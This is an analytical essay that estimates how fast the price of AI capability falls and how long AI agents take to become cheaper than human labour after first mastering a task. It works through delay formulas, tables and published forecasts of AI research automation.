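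The trend may also speed up, because AI companies increasingly use agents for their own research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Even with mild compounding, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the working-year horizon would be about 17 months away instead of 22.

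Agents may reach a time horizon of a working year much sooner on some kinds of software tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Redwood Research forecast a horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is far above METR's 27 hours, although METR's new tasks also have checkable answers. Either the forecast was too high or METR's tasks demand much more ingenuity. Despite its optimism about programming, Redwood Research put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

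### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI made an early estimate of how fast the price of a given level of performance falls. On six benchmarks, they tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match a given score. That price fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored higher at 12 cents per million. The fastest falls had all come in the most recent year, and Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

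These prices are per token, so they overstate the savings when newer models write much more. Gundlach and colleagues therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. Among models that offered a good score for their price, they found that the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), and 11.7-fold a year on competition math (5.3 to 25.9).

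Their estimate for software was a 4.7-fold fall in price, but the interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%. Software is the closest of the three fields to METR's tasks, so this uncertainty matters more here than the narrower ranges for science and math.

Prices fell faster at higher levels of performance. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. This is encouraging for buyers waiting for a new capability to become affordable, since they care about the price of performance that the best models have only just reached.

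The newest broad estimate comes from Roodman, who found a 13-fold yearly fall in price across five benchmarks in math, science and games. Tabarrok (2026) quotes a more extreme example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well in mid-2026 for 0.04 cents. That is a 725-fold fall in under 18 months, or at least 80-fold a year, which is far from typical compared with Roodman's estimate.

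*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of an unchanged model fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used per task faster than token prices fell.

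| Estimate | What it tracks | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Token price of the cheapest model reaching a score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | about 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Cost of a given score on five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Token prices across the market, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold |
| Zhu | Price per completed task | none |

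The estimates probably disagree in large part because the researchers tracked different prices. Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose. An employer deciding whether to replace a person's work with an agent's can pick the cheapest suitable model, so the larger estimated price falls are more relevant, but only if that model is as good on real work as on the benchmark. Removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data moved Zhu's index by 0.49 log points per year, which shows how much these estimates depend on the choice of tests.

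The cost of running the record-holding model rises 3- to 18-fold a year even though inference prices are falling. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Buyers then have to wait for the price of that new score to fall.

### From a cost ratio to a delay

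Let *c* be the cost ratio when an agent first completes a certain kind of task, and let the price of that capability fall by a factor of *F* each year. If wages stay the same, the cost ratio after *t* years is *c*/*F*ᵗ. It reaches 1 after a delay of

$$D = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log c}{\log F}\right)\ \text{years}$$

The logarithms can have any base. The cost ratio should include failed attempts.

In METR's data, a typical success near the horizon cost about 0.03 times as much as having a person do the task. With prices falling tenfold a year, that ratio gives no delay because its logarithm is negative. The agent is already cheaper than a person when it first manages the task. The ratio could be 33 times higher before a delay began, so even a large allowance for failed runs makes no difference.

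A ratio of 10 gives a delay of one year. Each doubling of the ratio adds 3.6 months, because log₁₀ 2 is 0.30 and 0.30 of a year is 3.6 months. An agent that first does a job at 20 times the human cost therefore matches the human cost after 15.6 months, and one that starts at 40 times matches it after 19.2 months.

The yearly fall in price matters as much as the starting ratio.

| Yearly fall in price | Delay at a ratio of 2 | Delay at a ratio of 10 | Delay at a ratio of 100 |
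|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 11 months | 38 months | 76 months |
| 5-fold | 5 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 13-fold | 3 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 31-fold | 2 months | 8 months | 16 months |

If prices per completed task have stopped falling, as in Zhu's least favorable measure, a ratio above 1 never reaches parity.

Some waits have been much shorter than average price trends imply. On competition math, Gundlach and colleagues found that a model costing 10 cents could match what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier. At the average rate for that benchmark, a tenfold price drop would take 11 months. On GPQA Diamond, however, progress under a fixed cost limit had leveled off, so buyers with small budgets were falling behind.

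Faster AI research should also shorten the wait. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. If research ran twice as fast, better algorithms would cut prices ninefold a year, and a total yearly fall of tenfold would become 30-fold. The delay at a ratio of 10 would then drop from 12 months to eight. The same speedup would also bring forward the date when agents can first do the work.

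Even if the delay stays constant in months, the gap between the measured and affordable horizons grows in hours. With a 12-month delay and a measured horizon that grows tenfold a year, the affordable horizon is always a tenth of the measured one. The gap is about 24 hours when the measured horizon is 27 hours, and 1,800 hours when it reaches 2,000.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* finds that the gap between models trained on small and large budgets eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, because even the cheaper model approaches the limit. Time horizons have no upper limit, and the paper lists them among the measures on which the gap persists. In its example, one software engineer checks the agent's code every few hours and wants each stretch to be correct, so a cheap model will eventually serve about as well as an expensive one. Another engineer wants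 the agent to work alone for as long as possible and will keep gaining from the expensive model. Whether affordable automation catches up with capability therefore depends partly on how an employer divides the work.

### A growing lag, or money to spare

Ord's prediction that practical use would fall further and further behind METR's chart requires the cost ratio at first success to rise with each new horizon, and to pass 1. A simple way to express this is

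$$c(H) = c_0\left(\frac{H}{27}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here *c*₀ is the cost ratio at today's 27-hour horizon, and γ sets how quickly the ratio grows with task length. The ratio stays constant if γ is 0 and doubles whenever the horizon does if γ is 1. The second case is roughly what would happen if an agent reread the whole record of its work at every step and got no discount for rereading.

The table shows the delays if prices fall tenfold a year. A starting ratio of 3% matches METR's data on typical successes, where the comparison is with a newcomer to the task. The ratio would be 30% if the comparison were with an insider who works ten times faster for the same wage.

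| Starting ratio | γ | Delay for a working month | Delay for a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 or 0.5 | none | none |
| 3% | 1 | none | 4 months |
| 30% | 0 | none | none |
| 30% | 0.5 | none | 5 months |
| 30% | 1 | 3 months | 16 months |

If AI labor starts at 3% of the human cost, γ must exceed 0.81 before a working year of it costs more than a person. AISI found that token needs grow as the 0.7 to 1 power of human time, which implies a γ between −0.3 and 0 if the price per token stays the same. That fit covers much shorter tasks, but it makes a long delay at newcomer prices look unlikely.

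Once the ratio passes 1, a positive γ permanently slows growth in the affordable horizon. Each doubling of the horizon takes 3.6 months and then adds 3.6γ months to the wait for lower prices. With a γ of 1, the affordable horizon would double every 7.2 months, close to the pace in METR's 2025 paper.

Redwood Research thinks γ has been about zero and the ratio far below 1, so cost causes no delay. Companies could bring the dates forward by spending more than 3% of a person's cost. How much this would help depends on the budget elasticity. If the elasticity is 1/3, going from 3% to 100% would raise the budget per task about 190-fold, because the ratio would grow 33-fold and the tasks would get 5.8 times longer. The 27-hour horizon would become about 156 hours, almost a working month, an increase equal to nine months of progress at the current pace.

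That is probably too optimistic for METR's tasks. METR tries to set its limits high enough that more tokens add little. At an elasticity of 0.1, raising the budget per task to parity, an increase of about 49-fold, would lengthen the horizon by only 48%, equivalent to two months of progress. The case for bringing dates forward is stronger in cybersecurity, where AISI found large gains from bigger budgets.

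Ord and Redwood Research therefore disagree more about two inputs, the starting ratio and γ, than about the formula. For software tasks with automatic scoring, the data up to early 2026 favor Redwood Research on both inputs. An employer who already has expert insiders could still face a delay of many months on the longest projects, but only if the ratio grows with task length.

### Paying more than a wage

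Cost parity is the point at which replacing a person starts to save money, but AI companies may have other reasons to use agents. If a company would pay up to *m* times what a person costs, the delay becomes

$$D = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log (c/m)}{\log F}\right)$$

A company willing to pay ten times the human cost faces no delay on a task with a ratio of 10.

Speed is one reason to pay more for an agent than for a person. At $120 an hour, a 2,000-hour project costs $240,000 and takes one person a year. If an agent could finish it in a month for three times as much, $720,000, the extra $480,000 would save 11 months, at about $44,000 a month.

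But the company could also wait for the agent to get cheaper. If prices fall tenfold a year, they fall by about 17% in a month, so starting the agent a month later would save about $126,000. Starting at once makes sense only if finishing a month earlier is worth more than that. If the company waited 5.7 months, the agent would cost the same as the person and would still finish the project more than five months sooner than the person would.

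Getting a month ahead can greatly increase an AI company's revenue. The AI Futures Project notes in its August 2026 update that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. At that rate, a company that is a month ahead of schedule has 21% more revenue at any given date. A single research project rarely puts a whole company a month ahead, but one that did would justify a budget far above its researchers' wages. Research results also help with later research, so delaying one project can delay others.

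Companies have paid such prices before. Gundlach and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 run of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, which cost about $3,000 per task. People usually solve these puzzles within minutes, so the model cost hundreds of times as much as paying a person. OpenAI was paying to find out what its model could do, which it couldn't have learned by hiring people to solve the puzzles.

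When no one has achieved a result before, there is no human cost to compare with the cost of automation. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. At an illustrative $5 per agent-hour, those 880,000 agent-hours would have cost $4.4 million. OpenAI might still have considered that a low price for the result, even though it is more than four times the prize.

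Even here, the company may have paid partly for speed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If other researchers were already close to a solution, the money bought an earlier proof of something people could have proved themselves.

Cost parity is therefore a reasonable threshold for ordinary software work, where an employer can hire someone to do the same job in time. For AI research it is probably too strict. The better threshold is whether the result is worth more than the best alternative use of the same money and computing power.

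### Costs that don't fall with token prices

The delay formula treats the agent's cost as a single amount that falls at a single rate. In research, an agent's work also requires experiments and, often, human review. Let $c_T$, $c_X$ and $r$ be the costs of tokens, experiments and review when the agent first succeeds, each as a share of what a person would cost in total. Parity comes when

$$c_T F_T^{-D} + c_X F_X^{-D} + r = 1$$

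$F_T$ and $F_X$ are the factors by which the prices of tokens and experiments for the same work fall each year. Review has no such factor because it takes human time.

Expensive experiments can make the delay far longer. Suppose the AI costs 10 times as much as the person in total, and experiments make up 80% of that, as they did in a typical run on the NanoGPT speedrun. Tokens then cost twice as much as the person, and experiments eight times as much. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that hardware gets 30% cheaper a year. If experiments get cheaper only at that rate, parity takes 5.8 years instead of one, and nearly all of the wait is for cheaper experiments. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) also found that the price of AI performance fell six times faster than the price of computing.

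This is close to a worst case. Agents could choose their experiments better or run them on fewer chips, as the human contributors to the speedrun did. If an agent needed a quarter as many experiments, the cost of experiments would fall from eight times the person's cost to twice, and the delay would fall from 5.8 years to about two. Better training methods would also reduce the cost of each experiment. A person doing comparable work on large models needs expensive experiments too, which raises the human cost in every ratio.

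Review usually adds less to the delay, but it limits the eventual saving. If tokens cost ten times as much as the person and review costs 24% of the human cost, as in GDPval, token costs have to fall to 76% of the human cost, which takes 13.4 months instead of 12. If review cost 90% of the human cost, the delay would be two years, and the employer would save at most a tenth.

A company's supply of chips can also limit how many agents it runs, whatever the price per token. An AI company that runs its own model doesn't pay the list price, but it can't use the chips that serve an agent to train models or run experiments. When chips are scarce, the real cost of an agent is the value of the experiments the company gives up to run it.

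So far, these limits don't seem to have stopped agents from speeding up research. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) summarizes the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

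The size of the speedup is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment measured the pace of progress, not the agents' cost, so it doesn't show that they were cheaper than people. It does suggest that a leading company can afford enough of them to speed up its work.

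### Inference cost in published forecasts

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out the cost of inference almost completely. Thomas Kwa built the model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, and without time horizons. Software efficiency *S* grows at a rate of

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}$$

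Here *L* is human labor, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can automate. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of all tasks doubles the labor available for each remaining one. The exponents α and ζ set how much research gains from extra labor and extra computing power, respectively, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. The share *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as the effective compute of the best AI, *C* times *S*, grows.

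Kwa assumes that once AI can automate a task, it works much faster than people, never holds up the rest of the work, and uses none of the research compute, *C*. This is a good approximation if the agents need little compute, but the model's own parameters suggest that heavy compute use would matter. Kwa takes the sum of labor's exponent, α, and compute's exponent, ζ, to be between 0.8 and 1, with α making up 12 to 35% of it. If α is 0.2 and ζ is 0.7, doubling the labor per task multiplies research output by 2^0.2, a 15% increase. Giving up 18% of the compute cancels that gain. Agents that double the labor per task are therefore worth at most 18% of the company's research compute, regardless of what the people they replace would have earned.

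Kwa also assumes that inference becomes more efficient at the same rate as training, fivefold a year in early 2026, so the model already includes one of the numbers needed to account for the cost of running agents. Adding that cost would make the median date for 99% automation later than mid-to-late 2032, probably by about a year if *D* were one year when agents could first do the work. Kwa's other assumptions are deliberately cautious. One is that AI never automates all of the research.

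The AI Futures Project defines its main coding milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which the leading company would rather give up all its human programmers than give up AI for coding. This definition doesn't require agents to be as cheap as engineers, since a company might keep agents that cost far more if they also produced far more.

The August update estimates the milestone's date in three ways, each of which treats cost differently. One uses METR's time horizons and, like any extrapolation from capability alone, ignores cost. Another uses AI companies' revenue, which reflects what customers will pay, but it ignores changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that serves customers.

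The forecasters' preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. This speedup comes from agents that the companies have decided to pay for, and the time engineers spend reviewing the agents' work reduces it. If agents became too expensive and companies rationed them, uplift would grow more slowly and the forecast date would move later. Measured uplift therefore accounts for cost better than a time horizon does, at least for costs that companies already face.

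In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. The full model requires an uplift of 32, which would take three and a half months longer. The forecasters think 32 is somewhat too high because the model leaves out AI that does coding tasks less efficiently than people. Even if an agent needs more resources than a person, it can free that person for other work, so leaving out inefficient agents makes the forecast later.

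Uncertainty about present uplift matters more than the cost ratio. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 something like a lower bound, since it comes from a METR study that METR thought had underestimated the benefit. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives 44 months instead of 21. This 23-month difference is nearly twice the one-year delay from a cost ratio of 10.

METR's Anthropic assessment then changed the forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was their most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. At that milestone, a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

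Their estimates range from February 2027, using the AI Futures Project's model with only the runs that match METR's assessment, to mid-2028, using employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. None of the methods they list has a separate term for the price of inference. Most extrapolate from the results of research that companies have already paid for, so these methods reflect current costs but assume that cost won't become a tighter limit as agents take on longer projects.

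One could check that assumption by tracking the share of research compute that AI companies spend on running agents. If the share stays small while agents do more of the research, ignoring inference costs makes the forecasts only slightly less accurate. If it rises until each extra agent uses compute that an experiment of equal value needs, adding agents will stop speeding up research, even if each one still costs less than a person.
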